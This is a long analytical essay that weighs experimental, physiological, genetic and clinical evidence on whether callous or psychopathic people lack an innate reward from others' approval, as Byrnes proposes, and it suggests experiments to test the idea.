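People dislike being excluded even when they have nothing to gain from being included. *Facing ostracism*, a study of facial expressions during the game, cites experiments in which exclusion still upset players who knew the others weren't real, who lost money when they received the ball, or who thought the others belonged to the Ku Klux Klan. Calculating the benefits of acceptance can hardly explain these reactions, so Cyberball is attractive for testing whether social reward is innate.

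The Klan result also suggests that the game measures more than approval reward. Byrnes ties approval reward to people one values, so a snub from people one detests shouldn't hurt in the same way. The other players also don't express any opinion of the participant. Being excluded may frustrate a separate drive to interact with people, or just take away the participant's control over the game. A callous person with no approval reward might therefore still be upset, though probably less than other people.

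In *Ostracism and aggression*, Wirth ran three experiments with Cyberball and measured psychopathic traits beforehand. In the first, players reported their mood and their sense of belonging and control right after the game and again a minute later. Exclusion initially hurt players with more psychopathic traits about as much as others, but a minute later it affected them less, and they were less tempted to be aggressive.

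This quicker recovery fits Byrnes's view that people constantly imagine what others think of them, since someone with a weak approval reward would have less reason to keep going over a snub. But it did not reappear in Wirth's third experiment, which tested immediate and delayed reactions in separate groups. In both groups, exclusion made players feel worse and more inclined to give others food they disliked, such as prunes, regardless of psychopathic traits. Those traits also made no difference in the second experiment, where players were only partly excluded. Detecting an effect of this kind takes a large sample, so small differences remain possible, but there was no sign that the initial hurt of exclusion was weaker in people with stronger psychopathic traits.

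In *Social exclusion evokes different psychophysiological responses*, Seeger, Brackmann and colleagues (2024) screened 1,612 volunteers and selected people with more extreme scores: 24 men high in Fearless Dominance and 17 high in Self-centered Impulsivity. Average joy fell by 0.4 points on a nine-point scale in both groups. The groups' skin conductance differed, but neither group reported a stronger emotional reaction to exclusion than the other.

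We can learn little about callousness from these men, because the two groups had similar scores for Coldheartedness. With groups of 24 and 17 men, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. The main analysis also had no ordinary comparison group, so it could not show whether both groups reacted less than most people would. The game did not convince the men that they were playing with people. On a six-point scale, they gave an average rating of 4.1 to the statement that they felt they were playing with a computer, and 2.2 to the same statement about people.

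Better evidence on callousness comes from *The association between interoception and psychopathic traits* (2026), a study of how people perceive their own bodies. In it, 114 adults played a 90-throw version of Cyberball and stopped receiving the ball after about the first ten throws. They then rated how strongly they had felt 14 bodily sensations, such as a lump in the throat, blushing or a pounding heart. Coldhearted people reported weaker sensations (−.20) and impulsive people reported stronger ones (.36). Fearless Dominance made no difference.

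The Coldheartedness result is in the direction Byrnes predicts. But the researchers left the people who had kept receiving the ball out of this analysis, so they can't rule out that coldhearted people report fewer sensations during any task. The participants also rated how far the game had threatened their sense of belonging and self-esteem, which is closer to approval than sensations are. The researchers used those ratings only to check that exclusion had worked, but comparing them with Coldheartedness would be easy and useful.

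Psychopathic people may have no trouble noticing exclusion. Brennan, Crowley and colleagues (2018) studied 76 adolescents and young adults in *Neural processing of social exclusion in individuals with psychopathic traits*. Those with more psychopathic traits had a stronger brain response to ambiguous exclusion and a weaker one to inclusion. Psychopathic people may dislike rejection without particularly enjoying acceptance. Byrnes's formula applies the same multiplier to pleasant and unpleasant reactions, so it doesn't predict this difference.

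Past rejection complicates all of these comparisons. The review *Experimental investigations of social exclusion among adolescents with psychiatric disorders* cites evidence that people who have been bullied react more strongly to exclusion. Seeger and colleagues suggest that impulsive people with psychopathic traits may be excluded more often in daily life. If so, their history of exclusion could make them more sensitive to rejection and hide a weak reward from approval.

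### Agreeing with a peer and joining in laughter

People can change their minds to match others because they want to be right or because they want to fit in. *Social information use in adolescents with conduct problems* (Gaule, Bevilacqua and colleagues, 2022) tested the first motive in boys aged 11 to 16. Each boy saw a picture of several dozen animals for six seconds and estimated how many there were. He then saw another adolescent's estimate and could revise his own. Thirty-two boys had serious conduct problems and high callous-unemotional traits, 31 had conduct problems and lower callous-unemotional traits, and 45 had neither.

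All three groups moved towards the other estimate by about the same amount, although the researchers had expected the callous boys to take less notice of it. The boys with conduct problems and lower callous-unemotional traits compromised less often, tending to keep their own answer or copy the other one.

Accurate answers earned points, so a boy who didn't care what anyone thought of him still had a reason to use the other adolescent's estimate. The result suggests that callous boys can learn from their peers, and that any lack of interest in approval doesn't come from ignoring other people. Researchers could test for a wish to fit in by showing the boys an obviously wrong estimate and telling half of them that the other adolescent would see their final answer. Boys who wanted approval should move further towards the wrong estimate if they were told this.

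Gaule and colleagues also cite research by Pardini on adolescents who had been through the courts. The more callous ones understood the social consequences of aggression but were more likely to endorse respect, revenge and dominance as goals. Wanting respect could mean wanting to be admired or wanting to be feared.

Laughter offers a more direct test of whether other people's pleasure is attractive. O'Nions, Lima and colleagues (2017), in *Reduced Laughter Contagion in Boys at Risk for Psychopathy*, played recordings of genuine laughter to 93 boys of the same age range and asked how much each sound made them feel like joining in or feeling the emotion. On a seven-point scale, the average was 4.15 for ordinary boys and 3.26 for disruptive boys with high callous-unemotional traits. The difference, about three quarters of a standard deviation, is large compared with most results on callousness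 and approval. The callous boys were about as good as the others at telling genuine laughter from posed laughter, so the difference wasn't simply due to mishearing it.

Disruptive boys with low callous-unemotional traits averaged 3.54, not significantly different from either other group. Disruptive boys in general might therefore have a reduced wish to join in. Some may have had bad experiences of other people's laughter, and O'Nions and colleagues point out that reduced responses to laughter could result from poor relationships as well as cause them.

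The laughter was recorded, so joining in would have brought the boys no practical benefit, and their answers probably don't reflect what laughter could get them. But the people laughing weren't thinking about the listener, so in Byrnes's terms the experiment mostly concerns sympathy reward. It supports the idea of a weak approval reward only if one mechanism produces both rewards, as his theory assumes.

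Callous people may catch all kinds of behaviour less easily from others, not just pleasurable ones like laughter. *People that score high on psychopathic traits are less likely to yawn* reports a similar reduction in contagious yawning, which isn't much of a pleasure. A useful follow-up would compare friendly laughter with mocking laughter. *Detecting social cues conveyed by laughter and associations with callous-unemotional traits* describes laughs that convey friendliness or control, which adults can tell apart by ear. If callous boys lacked only the wish for friendly contact, they should be slow to join in with the friendly laughs but not the controlling ones.

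### Giving when somebody is watching

Byrnes's theory predicts that an audience with no power to help or harm will have little effect on people with psychopathic traits. This is difficult to test because audience effects are small in most people. *No good deed goes unpunished*, a review of the social costs of generosity, cites a meta-analysis in which being observed made people slightly more generous on average, though the effect varied widely between situations. Public recognition can even make people less willing to give blood.

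Some of the clearest effects occur when the audience matters to the giver's future. *Reputational concerns, not altruism, motivate restraint when gambling with other people's money* describes an experiment in which Bereczkei and colleagues asked students to volunteer for charities. When classmates could see the answers, the share who volunteered rose from 25% to 50%. In other experiments, audiences increased generosity particularly among egoistic and Machiavellian people. White's survey found the same preference for public helping among students with selfish and manipulative psychopathic traits.

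Approval reward isn't needed to explain these results, because a good reputation also brings material benefits. In a game run by Sylwester and Roberts, players who were generous in the first round attracted more generous partners in the second and earned more overall. To find out whether selfish people also enjoy being thought well of, researchers need to give them an audience they can't profit from.

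An experiment on narcissism came closer to this. In *I'm More Prosocial than Others*, 200 participants each received ten yuan for taking part, and then a charity volunteer knocked on the door and asked for money for homeless people. Half could put their donation into a box in front of the volunteer, and half could leave it in an envelope in a nearby room. The researchers concluded that narcissism made people more generous in public. The volunteer had little to offer donors, though some people may give just to end an awkward silence.

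*Being watched* used a better control. Participants made choices while seeing a person on video who was either watching them live or had been recorded earlier. They saw a face in both cases, but only the live observer could form an opinion of them. Participants were somewhat more generous when the observer was live. Those with more social anxiety showed a larger increase in how generous they said they were, which suggests that the method detects concern about other people's judgement. Byrnes's theory predicts a smaller increase in callous people, which researchers could test by repeating the experiment with a measure of callousness.

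Feedback experiments could use a similar comparison. In *Social Media Approval Reduces Emotional Arousal for People High in Narcissism*, all participants were first excluded in Cyberball, and some then received approval on social media. The approval calmed narcissistic people. Repeating this experiment with people chosen for callousness would show whether approval comforts them too, provided that a control group received a pleasant message that wasn't about them.

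### Approval from a stranger who can never be of use

To separate intrinsic from instrumental approval, an experiment has to make participants believe that a person is pleased with them and that they have nothing to gain from that person's opinion. Most of the tasks above meet only one of these conditions.

| Task | Does a person seem to judge the participant? | Could a good opinion be useful? |
|---|---|---|
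| Pressing a key for Likes | No | No |
| Winning applause for an avatar | No | No |
| Cyberball | Perhaps, if the participant believes the others are real | Hardly |
| Volunteering in front of classmates | Yes | Yes |
| Making choices in front of a live observer | Yes | Hardly |

The following design would meet both. Researchers would first choose participants who range widely in callousness, without asking whether they like approval. They would also measure manipulativeness and narcissism, since either could hide a deficit. Each participant would record a short story about something they had done well. A stranger in another country would listen to it, rate it out of ten and write the participant a note of a few sentences. The stranger would never learn the participant's name, and neither could contact the other. The researchers would not read the note, so the participant could not use it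 to impress them.

A participant with a high mark would first see the mark and learn that the note was warm. He could then spend part of his fee, privately and by computer, to read the note. Without the mark, someone with no interest in approval might pay to read the note just to find out whether he tells stories well.

Some people would pay just because they were curious or liked reading kind words. Participants could therefore also buy a note in which the same stranger praised somebody else. If a person paid 60p for the note about himself and 20p for the other one, the approval would be worth about 40p to him. A person with no approval reward should pay roughly the same for both. To check that he valued other things normally, the experimenters would measure how hard he worked for small sums of money.

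In another condition, the note would be useful because a panel would read it when choosing people for a well-paid job. Byrnes's hypothesis would be strongly supported if callous participants paid as much as others for the useful note to reach the panel, but no extra for the useless one. If they valued the useless note about themselves as much as other people did, that would count against the hypothesis. If they valued neither approval nor money much, the problem would be broader than approval.

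Because a learned pleasure can persist after it stops being useful, the experiment should continue for several weeks, with new stories and new strangers. Under the simple learning rule, with a learning rate of 0.1, the learned part of a note's value would shrink by a tenth each time a note led to nothing. After 20 such notes, about 12% of it would remain. Ordinary people might also tire of the notes, so the experiment should test whether callous people lose interest faster, and whether they lose more interest in notes about themselves than in notes about others.

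The same set-up could test disapproval. Suppose a stranger has received a false report that the participant invented his story. The participant could pay to correct the mistake, although he would never meet the stranger and the false belief could not harm him. He could also pay to correct the same mistake about another participant, which would show how much he cared about accuracy or fairness. If he paid more to correct the mistake about himself, that would suggest the stranger's low opinion bothered him in itself.

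Researchers would need about 190 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −.20 between callousness and how much people value approval that is of no use to them, and about 780 for a correlation of −.10. To test whether some people get no reward from approval at all, they would need a different sample that included prisoners with very high scores on Hare's checklist. Each participant would also have to make enough choices for researchers to estimate how much that person values a stranger's good opinion.

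## Bodily arousal and brain activity

Byrnes thinks that low physiological arousal causes psychopathy. Researchers have measured heart rate and sweating in antisocial people for decades, and they have fairly good evidence that callous and manipulative offenders react slightly less than others to threats. Other explanations of psychopathy also predict this weak reaction. There is much less evidence about how these offenders' bodies and brains react to being liked or disliked.

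### Resting level and momentary response

Byrnes's multiplier depends on brief jumps in arousal. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* distinguishes these from tonic arousal, a slowly changing level that may be high in the morning and low in the afternoon. Skin conductance measures how easily skin carries a current, and it rises when people sweat. Suppose two men have resting levels of 10 and 4 microsiemens, and both levels rise by 1 when their boss walks in. The second man has much lower resting arousal, but on Byrnes's account the boss's mood should matter equally to both.

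Byrnes thinks the brain controls arousal mainly through the locus coeruleus, a cluster of about 30,000 neurons in the brainstem whose activity can rise and fall within half a second. Studies of psychopathy mostly rely on slower signals from the body. Skin conductance reflects the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action. Heart rate is harder to interpret because, as *No Association Between Autonomic Functioning and Psychopathy and Aggression* explains, the sympathetic system speeds the heart up and the parasympathetic system slows it down. A slow heart rate could therefore reflect low sympathetic activity or high parasympathetic activity.

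The same paper describes two older theories. According to low arousal theory, people with an underactive nervous system behave badly to raise their arousal to a comfortable level. In fearlessness theory, low arousal is a sign that someone isn't afraid of the consequences. Byrnes's suggestion that bored psychopaths find cruelty stimulating is a version of low arousal theory and mostly concerns the resting level of arousal, while his explanation of weak approval reward concerns jumps in arousal. A person could have a low resting level with normal jumps, or the reverse, so evidence for one half of his account doesn't necessarily support the other.

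### Heart rate and skin conductance

The best-known finding is that antisocial people tend to have a low resting heart rate. In *Heart rate and skin conductance associations with physical aggression*, De Looff, Cornet and colleagues (2022) combined 769 results from 101 studies and called resting heart rate the best replicated biological correlate of antisocial behaviour. Portnoy and Farrington found the link in a meta-analysis of 114 studies, whatever the participants' age or sex, but its strength depended on the kind of antisocial behaviour measured.

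Psychopathy may be an exception. *Born this way?*, a review of the causes of psychopathy, describes a meta-analysis of 95 studies (Lorber, 2004) that separated psychopathy from aggression and found no significant link between psychopathy and heart rate, either at rest or in response to a task. A slow pulse therefore seems to be linked more to rule-breaking than to callousness, and even a clear link with callousness would concern the wrong kind of arousal.

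Skin conductance data give Byrnes more support. In Lorber's analysis, psychopathy was associated with lower skin conductance at rest and during tasks, and with smaller changes when a task began, while aggression was associated with larger changes. Byrnes's two ASPD groups, one with low arousal and one with an anger problem, should differ in this way. De Looff and colleagues also found the largest effects for psychopathy and for the most violent offenders. But the effects in their data went in both directions and depended on the task and the method of calculation, so selective citation of the studies could support almost any position.

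A meta-analysis pooled 34 studies comparing children and adolescents with conduct problems to those without. The groups differed in skin conductance during tasks but not on any resting measure, which suggests that bodily reactions matter more than resting levels. However, conduct problems are not the same as callousness, and many children who have them feel guilty after misbehaving.

The most useful result for Byrnes comes from *Impaired processing of threat in psychopathy* (2019), a meta-analysis of male offenders assessed with Hare's checklists. Men with higher Factor 1 scores, which cover callousness, charm and manipulation, responded less to threat (r = −.22, confidence interval −.28 to −.17; 12 studies, 1,112 men). Factor 2 scores, which cover impulsivity and rule-breaking, were unrelated to the response (r = −.005; nine studies, 801 men). Total scores were also unrelated, so studies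 that report only totals can miss the effect. That may be why another meta-analysis, of 28 results, found a correlation of just .01 between total psychopathy and emotional responsiveness.

A correlation of −.22 is too small to remove anyone's approval reward. Suppose the average man's arousal rises by 10 units when he notices someone important, with a standard deviation of 4. If reactions to people follow the same pattern as reactions to threat, a man two standard deviations above average on Factor 1 would have a predicted rise of 10 − (2 × .22 × 4), or about 8.2. Byrnes's multiplier would then leave him with 82% of the usual reward. Noisy measurement probably hides part of the effect, but even a true correlation of −.5 would leave him with 60%. He would have almost no approval reward only if his arousal were far below what his Factor 1 score predicts, or if his reactions to people were much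 weaker than his reactions to threat.

The Factor 2 result fits poorly with another of Byrnes's ideas. In an exchange with another writer, he tentatively suggested that Factor 1 traits come from weak arousal in social situations, while Factor 2 traits come from low arousal in general, which makes people seek excitement. If so, men with high Factor 2 scores should have reacted less even to threats that are not especially social, such as electric shocks, but they reacted normally. Byrnes could reply that boredom depends on resting arousal, which these tests were not designed to measure.

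Some studies find no link between bodily arousal and psychopathy. *No Association Between Autonomic Functioning and Psychopathy and Aggression* found no link with either trait in young adults with multiple problems. *Psychopathy and arousal*, the 1977 review that disputed low arousal, also suggested that arousal changes faster and by more in psychopaths than in other people. In Byrnes's formula, bigger jumps in arousal would make a person care more about approval. Lorber's later and larger analysis suggests the opposite of the 1977 claim for skin conductance, so that claim is probably wrong as a general rule, though it may describe some aggressive offenders.

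The surveys are also hard to compare with this evidence, because most research on enjoying admiration used questionnaires with students and online volunteers, while much of the physiological research used Hare's checklist with offenders. Some studies suggest that self-report scores for callousness and manipulation share less than 3% of their variation with clinicians' ratings of the same traits. If so, the volunteers who called themselves callous but enjoyed compliments may have had normal arousal. This could explain the survey results for Byrnes, but it also means that he can't cite the surveys as support where they agree with him, as they do on shame.

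### When another person causes the arousal

Researchers usually test arousal with loud noises, shocks or unpleasant pictures. Bertoldi, Patrick and colleagues (2025) used a countdown task with children in *Electrodermal reactivity in an aversive countdown task*. In this kind of task, participants wait for something unpleasant, and nobody approves or disapproves of them while they wait. A weak reaction to a countdown supports Byrnes's hypothesis only if the same person also reacts weakly to a smile or a frown.

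Raine and colleagues came closer with an experiment in which participants, including men with ASPD, gave a videotaped speech about their own faults. The antisocial men had lower skin conductance and heart rates during the speech than other participants. *Born this way?* links this result to Yildirim and Derksen's proposal that psychopathic people have typical arousal at rest but dampened arousal during frightening or socially unpleasant experiences. Byrnes's multiplier requires almost exactly this pattern, although Lorber found low skin conductance at rest, which does not fit the claim that resting arousal is typical.

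A single measurement of arousal during the speech can't show whether low arousal leads to indifference, as Byrnes thinks, or indifference leads to low arousal. People sweat when they describe their faults to an audience partly because they mind what the audience thinks, so someone who didn't mind, for whatever reason, would stay calm. Threat experiments avoid this problem because a noise can startle a man who doesn't care about anyone's opinion.

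An experiment could separate cause from effect by changing arousal. If Byrnes is right, a drug that briefly raised a callous man's arousal should make him care more about a stranger's good opinion while it lasted. If his indifference came first, the drug might make him alert or jittery but no more interested in the stranger.

In *How do people with antisocial personality disorder*, Degouis et al. (2023) compared people who had ASPD with and without psychopathy as they recalled memories important to their sense of who they were. Among people with both conditions, those who scored higher on Factor 1 had weaker skin conductance responses. Byrnes thinks that thoughts about absent people produce real rewards all day long, so he should expect a callous person to have a weak bodily response to emotional memories. But the ASPD group without psychopathy also had lower skin conductance during the task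 than at rest. If that group consists mainly of people with an anger problem, Byrnes gives no reason why important memories should leave them calm.

A closer test would record the first second after someone looks at the participant. *Diagnosing callous-unemotional personality traits by heart rate orienting responses* proposes diagnosing callousness from the brief change in heart rate when people turn their attention to pictures of threat or distress. It argues that raters using Hare's checklist can only infer a lack of empathy. Replacing the pictures with faces that look towards or away from the viewer would make this a test of Byrnes's multiplier.

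The fault could also be poor sensing of the body rather than weak signals. Dolan (2026), in *What if psychopathic behavior stems from a surprisingly basic physical glitch?*, reports on a review that links psychopathy to problems in how the brain senses and regulates the state of the body. In Byrnes's theory, Ana estimates Ben's mood with predictors that learned from her own bodily feelings. If she sensed her own body poorly, those predictors would learn badly, and she would hardly register Ben's pleasure even if her arousal were normal. Her sympathy and approval reward would then be weak, as Byrnes expects, but because of her estimate of Ben's feelings, not the multiplier. Either fault could explain why coldhearted people reported weaker sensations after exclusion in Cyberball.

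### Reward in brain scans

Functional MRI, the most common brain scan in this research, tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. Studies of reward focus on the nucleus accumbens, a small region deep in the brain that becomes more active when people expect to win something.

In the best-known study of reward and psychopathy, Buckholtz and colleagues (2010) gave amphetamine to volunteers from the general population and measured how much dopamine the nucleus accumbens released. They also scanned volunteers who were waiting for a chance to win money. Those with more impulsive and antisocial traits released more dopamine and had a stronger brain response while waiting. Fearless Dominance, the bold and charming side of psychopathy, did not predict either result.

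These results make it unlikely that impulsive people with psychopathic traits have a general reward deficit. This is consistent with Byrnes's hypothesis, which requires their other drives to have normal strength. But he would probably assign these traits to the anger group, and the reward was money. It would be more relevant to scan callous people while they wait to learn what a stranger thinks of them, especially if the same people were also scanned while waiting for money. Low activity for the stranger's opinion and normal activity for the money would be good evidence of a deficit specific to social approval.

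There is less brain research on social acceptance, and most of it is indirect. Brennan and colleagues found a weaker brain response to inclusion, which is one hint that people with psychopathic traits find acceptance less rewarding. Viding and McCrory (2019) argued that children at risk of psychopathy may find closeness to other people less rewarding from early on, so they have less reason to learn the habits that keep relationships going. Their proposal is the closest in mainstream psychology to Byrnes's, but it concerns closeness rather than approval, and a boy who doesn't enjoy being close to his classmates might still love to impress them.

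Any single scan deserves little weight. Deming and Koenigs (2020) combined 25 functional MRI studies and found that psychopathy was associated with more activity in several regions, including the amygdala, which should be underactive according to many theories. Jalava and colleagues (2021) examined research on brain structure and found that review articles cited null results much less often than the original studies reported them, so the reviews made the abnormalities look more consistent than they were. Larsen's objection that head injuries and drug use can distort prisoners' scans also applies here.

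Byrnes's theory is especially hard to test with brain scans, because his circuit would consist of small, unidentified groups of neurons. Ordinary functional MRI averages activity over cubes about three millimetres across, and the locus coeruleus is narrower than that. A normal scan could not rule out his circuit, and abnormal activity in the nucleus accumbens would not show that the circuit was responsible.

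### Four other explanations

Psychologists have several older explanations of psychopathy, none of which requires a missing approval reward. These explanations differ most clearly from the approval-reward hypothesis on praise and criticism that have no practical consequences.

| Explanation | Praise that is of no use | Criticism that can do no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Missing approval reward | Little pleasure | Little discomfort |
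| Weak fear | Normal pleasure | Little dread beforehand, though it may sting when it comes |
| Weak response to others' distress | Normal pleasure | Normal discomfort, unless the critic is hurt and not angry |
| Narrow attention | Normal pleasure if he is attending to it, little if he is busy | The same |
| Strong pull of immediate reward | Normal or strong pleasure | Normal discomfort, but a tempting prize easily outweighs it |

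Clinicians have described psychopaths as fearless since at least the 1940s, and the threat results for Factor 1 fit this description well. *Skin Conductance Responses to a Discrete Threat in Virtual Reality* cautions that researchers define and measure fear in different ways, and that its link with particular psychopathic traits in children is still unsettled. Weak fear also explains the surveys of adults better than a missing approval reward does. Someone who enjoys approval but doesn't fear disapproval would report normal enjoyment of admiration and little shame. In Byrnes's theory, low arousal should weaken both feelings.

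Blair and colleagues (2004) tested how offenders learn from gains and losses. Eight numbers appeared on a screen ten times each. Offenders won points if they pressed the space bar for four of the numbers and lost points if they pressed it for the other four, in amounts from 1 to 2,000. Psychopathic offenders learned to press for the winning numbers as well as other offenders did, but they pressed for the losing numbers more often, and they did not learn better when the losses were larger.

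Losing points involves no disapproval, so this suggests a broader problem than a missing approval reward. Byrnes has questioned whether the problem is with learning. The men may have found losses less unpleasant than others would, or they may have enjoyed pressing the bar to see what happened. He has also suggested that arousal contributes to the dislike of losing. But if low arousal makes losing points less unpleasant, it affects more than social rewards, and his explanation of callousness requires the multiplier to leave most other drives unaffected.

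**Weak response to others' distress.** On this view, a crying or frightened face normally stops people from hurting someone, but is less likely to stop callous people. They would feel little guilt or concern but would like being admired as much as anyone. Adults' answers to the Social Reward Questionnaire match this closely, as does the survey of 739 people, in which callousness was associated with less guilt but ordinary levels of shame. The laughter experiment fits less well, because it suggests that callous boys also react weakly to other people's pleasure. Byrnes's theory has an advantage here because it covers both pleasure and distress.

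Some psychologists think psychopathic people can feel fear and concern but overlook whatever is irrelevant to their current goal. Newman and colleagues (2010) showed 125 male prisoners coloured letters, some of which warned of a possible shock, and measured how strongly the men blinked at sudden noises. Men with more psychopathic traits had a weaker startle when the task made them concentrate on something other than the warning, but a normal startle when they had to watch for it.

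Meffert and colleagues (2013) found a similar result for empathy. They scanned 18 psychopathic offenders and a comparison group while they watched films of one hand touching another lovingly, hurting it or pushing it away. The offenders' brains responded less than the comparison group's, but the difference shrank when the researchers asked everyone to try to feel what the people in the films felt.

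If attention works the same way for approval, a psychopathic man would enjoy a compliment he was hoping for but barely notice one that came while he was doing something else. He would also seldom imagine what others thought of him. Attention could also explain why studies using games with Likes or applause as the prize found so little, since the symbol of approval was what players were trying to win.

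Drayton and colleagues (2018) found something similar in 106 men at a high-security prison. The men had to say how many dots they could see while a cartoon figure on the screen sometimes saw a different number. People usually answer more slowly when the figure's view differs from their own, even though it is irrelevant to the task. Men with higher scores on Hare's checklist slowed down less. But when asked how many dots the figure saw, these men did about as well as the others.

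Byrnes suspects that the causation runs the other way. Most people may take up other people's points of view automatically because doing so has often felt good, and someone who got no pleasure from it would never form the habit. The dot task can't settle this, but researchers could test it by asking callous people to concentrate on a stranger's warm opinion of them. Their pleasure should rise towards normal if inattention is the cause. If the reward is missing, they would understand that the stranger liked them but still not care.

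The findings of Buckholtz and colleagues suggest that some people with psychopathic traits pursue an immediate reward so eagerly that they disregard everything else. Such a man might love being praised and still steal from the friend who praised him, because he gets the money now and loses the friend's respect later. He would then look indifferent to approval. To test this, researchers could offer him a choice between praise and a sum of money worth slightly more, first with both given today and then with both delayed by a month. If his problem is impatience, he should choose praise about as often as other people do when both rewards arrive at the same time.

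One person may have more than one of these problems. Weak fear and weak reactions to distress seem to be linked mainly to Factor 1, and the pull of immediate reward to Factor 2. In callous adults, weak fear and a weak response to distress together explain most of the existing results at least as well as a missing approval reward does. This explanation is also compatible with their enjoyment of admiration without further explanation.

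### What twin studies show about "innate"

Byrnes's claim is about a reward that people are born with, so it is natural to look for support in genetics. Twin studies compare identical twins, who share essentially all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genetic differences between people. The simplest estimate of heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that goes with genetic differences, is:

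heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

If callousness correlated at .60 in identical pairs and .30 in fraternal pairs, heritability would be 2 × .30, or 60%.

Viding and colleagues (2005) used teachers' ratings of about 3,700 pairs of seven-year-old twins in England and Wales to estimate why some children have very high callous-unemotional traits. Genes accounted for about 67% of the difference between these children and the average child, and growing up in the same home accounted for almost none. Other twin studies have estimated the genetic contribution at roughly a third to two thirds. Parenting alone is therefore unlikely to produce callousness.

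The heritability of callousness does not show what the genes do. Genes that weakened fear, narrowed attention or dulled the response to crying would make callousness just as heritable as genes that weakened approval reward. The genes also don't have to act directly on any reward. A boy might inherit a fearless temperament, get into fights, lose his friends and learn to expect nothing from other people's opinions. His identical twin would tend to go through the same things, so a twin study would count the result as genetic even though rejection was part of the cause. Byrnes accepts that genes can work through childhood experience in this way.

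A twin study could provide a better test if it measured enjoyment of useless praise as well as callousness. Researchers could then check whether one twin's callousness predicted the other's indifference to such praise more strongly in identical pairs than in fraternal pairs. If it did, that would show that some of the same genes influence both traits. In the adult surveys, however, a person's callousness was almost unrelated to their enjoyment of admiration, so there is little connection for shared genes to explain unless useless praise gives a different result.

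Hyde and colleagues (2016) followed 561 families with adopted children. Toddlers whose biological mothers had a history of antisocial behaviour showed more callous-unemotional behaviour, although they had little or no contact with those mothers. This inherited risk had less effect when the adoptive mother gave the child a lot of positive reinforcement, such as praise. If these children had been born unable to enjoy approval, her praise should have done little for them. However, some of the benefit may have come from affection or something else she gave them, and most of these children will not grow up to be psychopaths, so a small group who don't respond to praise could still exist.

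## Clinical descriptions and life histories

If a few people get nothing from approval, clinicians have probably met some of them. A survey of several hundred volunteers can easily miss such people, whereas a psychiatrist who spends months with a patient may notice behaviour that questionnaires don't cover, such as wrecking a good career for no apparent reason. Case histories can't show how common this behaviour is, because clinicians choose which patients to write about. They are also poor evidence about causes, because a man who feels no shame may also be fearless and impulsive, and his psychiatrist can't separate the effects of these traits.

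### Cleckley's patients

The most influential case histories are the 15 that the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley published in *The Mask of Sanity* (1941). Cleckley's patients passed mental examinations easily, talked pleasantly and saw nothing wrong with themselves. As The New Republic's *The Man Who Invented the “Psychopath”* explains, he compared their condition to an emotional form of aphasia, in which a patient can mimic the sounds of speech but doesn't understand their meaning.

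Max, a clever and likeable army veteran who had boxed, was repeatedly in trouble over brawls and petty frauds. His psychiatric record helped keep him out of prison, but once on a ward he would insist that he was sane and should go home. Roberta, aged about 20, had stolen and lied for years. Her father told Cleckley that she stayed perfectly at ease when the family caught her in an outlandish lie. Tom, about the same age, stole things he could have paid for or had no use for, and the police had locked him up some 50 or 60 times.

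Cleckley derived 16 criteria from his cases. Noba, an online psychology textbook, notes that some describe apparent good health, such as charm and an absence of nervousness, while others describe irresponsibility or an inability to love. Roberta illustrates a lack of remorse or shame, and Tom illustrates what Cleckley called inadequately motivated antisocial behaviour. Both meet his final criterion, a failure to follow any life plan.

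Roberta stayed calm and seems not to have been hurt by her parents' disapproval, as Byrnes's theory predicts. But her parents were also upset and could punish her. Someone unmoved by others' distress or unafraid of punishment might have looked just as calm, so her case doesn't favour a missing approval reward over these explanations.

Tom's thefts are harder for the theory to explain. Most people who felt a faint urge to steal something useless would think of the disgrace and decide not to. If disgrace meant nothing to Tom, even a faint urge could be enough to make him steal. But this doesn't explain why he had the urge, and Byrnes would probably have to attribute it to boredom, as he does with cruelty.

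Cleckley thought his patients were capable of vanity and shallow self-pity, but not of the kind of pride that sustains a person. If pride comes from imagining other people's approval, as Byrnes thinks, their lack of it supports his hypothesis. Their vanity does not, because a vain person enjoys being admired. A patient who was vain but lacked this pride would resemble Byrnes's imaginary Phoebe in having an approval reward that worked around other people but not when alone.

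These cases also have weaknesses as evidence. *The Great American Disorder* (2026), a reappraisal of the book in a Scandinavian psychology journal, observes that Cleckley nearly called psychopathy a form of psychosis in the first edition but changed his mind in later ones. It finds the same ambivalence in the cases, which do not keep to a sober clinical tone. Researchers still disagree about what Cleckley meant, and *Cleckley's psychopaths* was the first to systematically rate the 15 patients against his criteria. Even a close match would prove little, because he derived the criteria from the patients.

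A psychiatrist also has to judge remorse from what the patient shows. *Men with psychopathic tendencies are better at faking remorse, study finds* (Dolan, 2021) reports that people with more psychopathic traits tend to be better at convincing others that they are sorry. Case histories may therefore overrepresent patients who didn't try to fake remorse or who faked it unconvincingly.

### The pity play

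The psychologist Martha Stout thinks psychopathic people can be recognized by their habit of seeking pity. In *The Sociopath Next Door*, she recalls interviewing a con man when she was a graduate student. She asked him what he wanted most in life, expecting him to mention money or staying out of prison, and he said he liked people to feel sorry for him. Stout came to believe that the most reliable sign of an unscrupulous person is an appeal to sympathy, which she calls the "pity play", especially when it comes from someone who keeps hurting people. Pity makes others lower their guard and forgive things they would otherwise resent.

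Byrnes's explanation is that most people dislike being pitied, and that people with little approval reward do not. To see how this could work in his formula, suppose Ana could get a friend to pay her rent by telling him a sad story. The money is worth 4 to her, but having him feel bad whenever he thinks of her is worth −5, so she keeps quiet. If her arousal fell to a fifth of its usual size, his pity would be worth only −1, and telling the story would leave her 3 better off.

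The con man's answer doesn't quite fit this explanation. He said that he enjoyed pity, not that he put up with it for money. If he meant this literally, he had a strong appetite for this kind of attention, which is odd in a man who is supposed to be indifferent to how others feel about him. He may have been describing a learned pleasure, like a salesman's pleasure in his customers' smiles, and he may also have been hoping that Stout would feel sorry for him.

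Stout's book can't show which of these is right. She says her cases are composites, each combining many people and altering the details. They illustrate her beliefs about sociopaths but can't be used to test them.

The closest research to a test looks at people who present themselves as both victims and morally good. Ok and colleagues (2021), in *Signaling virtuous victimhood as indicators of Dark Triad personalities*, first showed that doing so can persuade others to give resources without getting anything in return. They then found that people with more narcissistic, Machiavellian or psychopathic traits did it more often, even after controlling for demographic and economic factors commonly associated with being a victim. This supports Stout's observation in a general way.

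The details are less favourable to Byrnes. When Ok and colleagues looked at narrower traits, only a willingness to manipulate people amorally and communal narcissism, in which people believe they are exceptionally kind, predicted this behaviour. Bates, Grant and colleagues repeated the main tests in a preregistered study of 750 people and again found large associations with communal narcissism and Machiavellianism. Byrnes thinks narcissists have an unusually strong approval reward, so being pitied should be more unpleasant for them than for other people.

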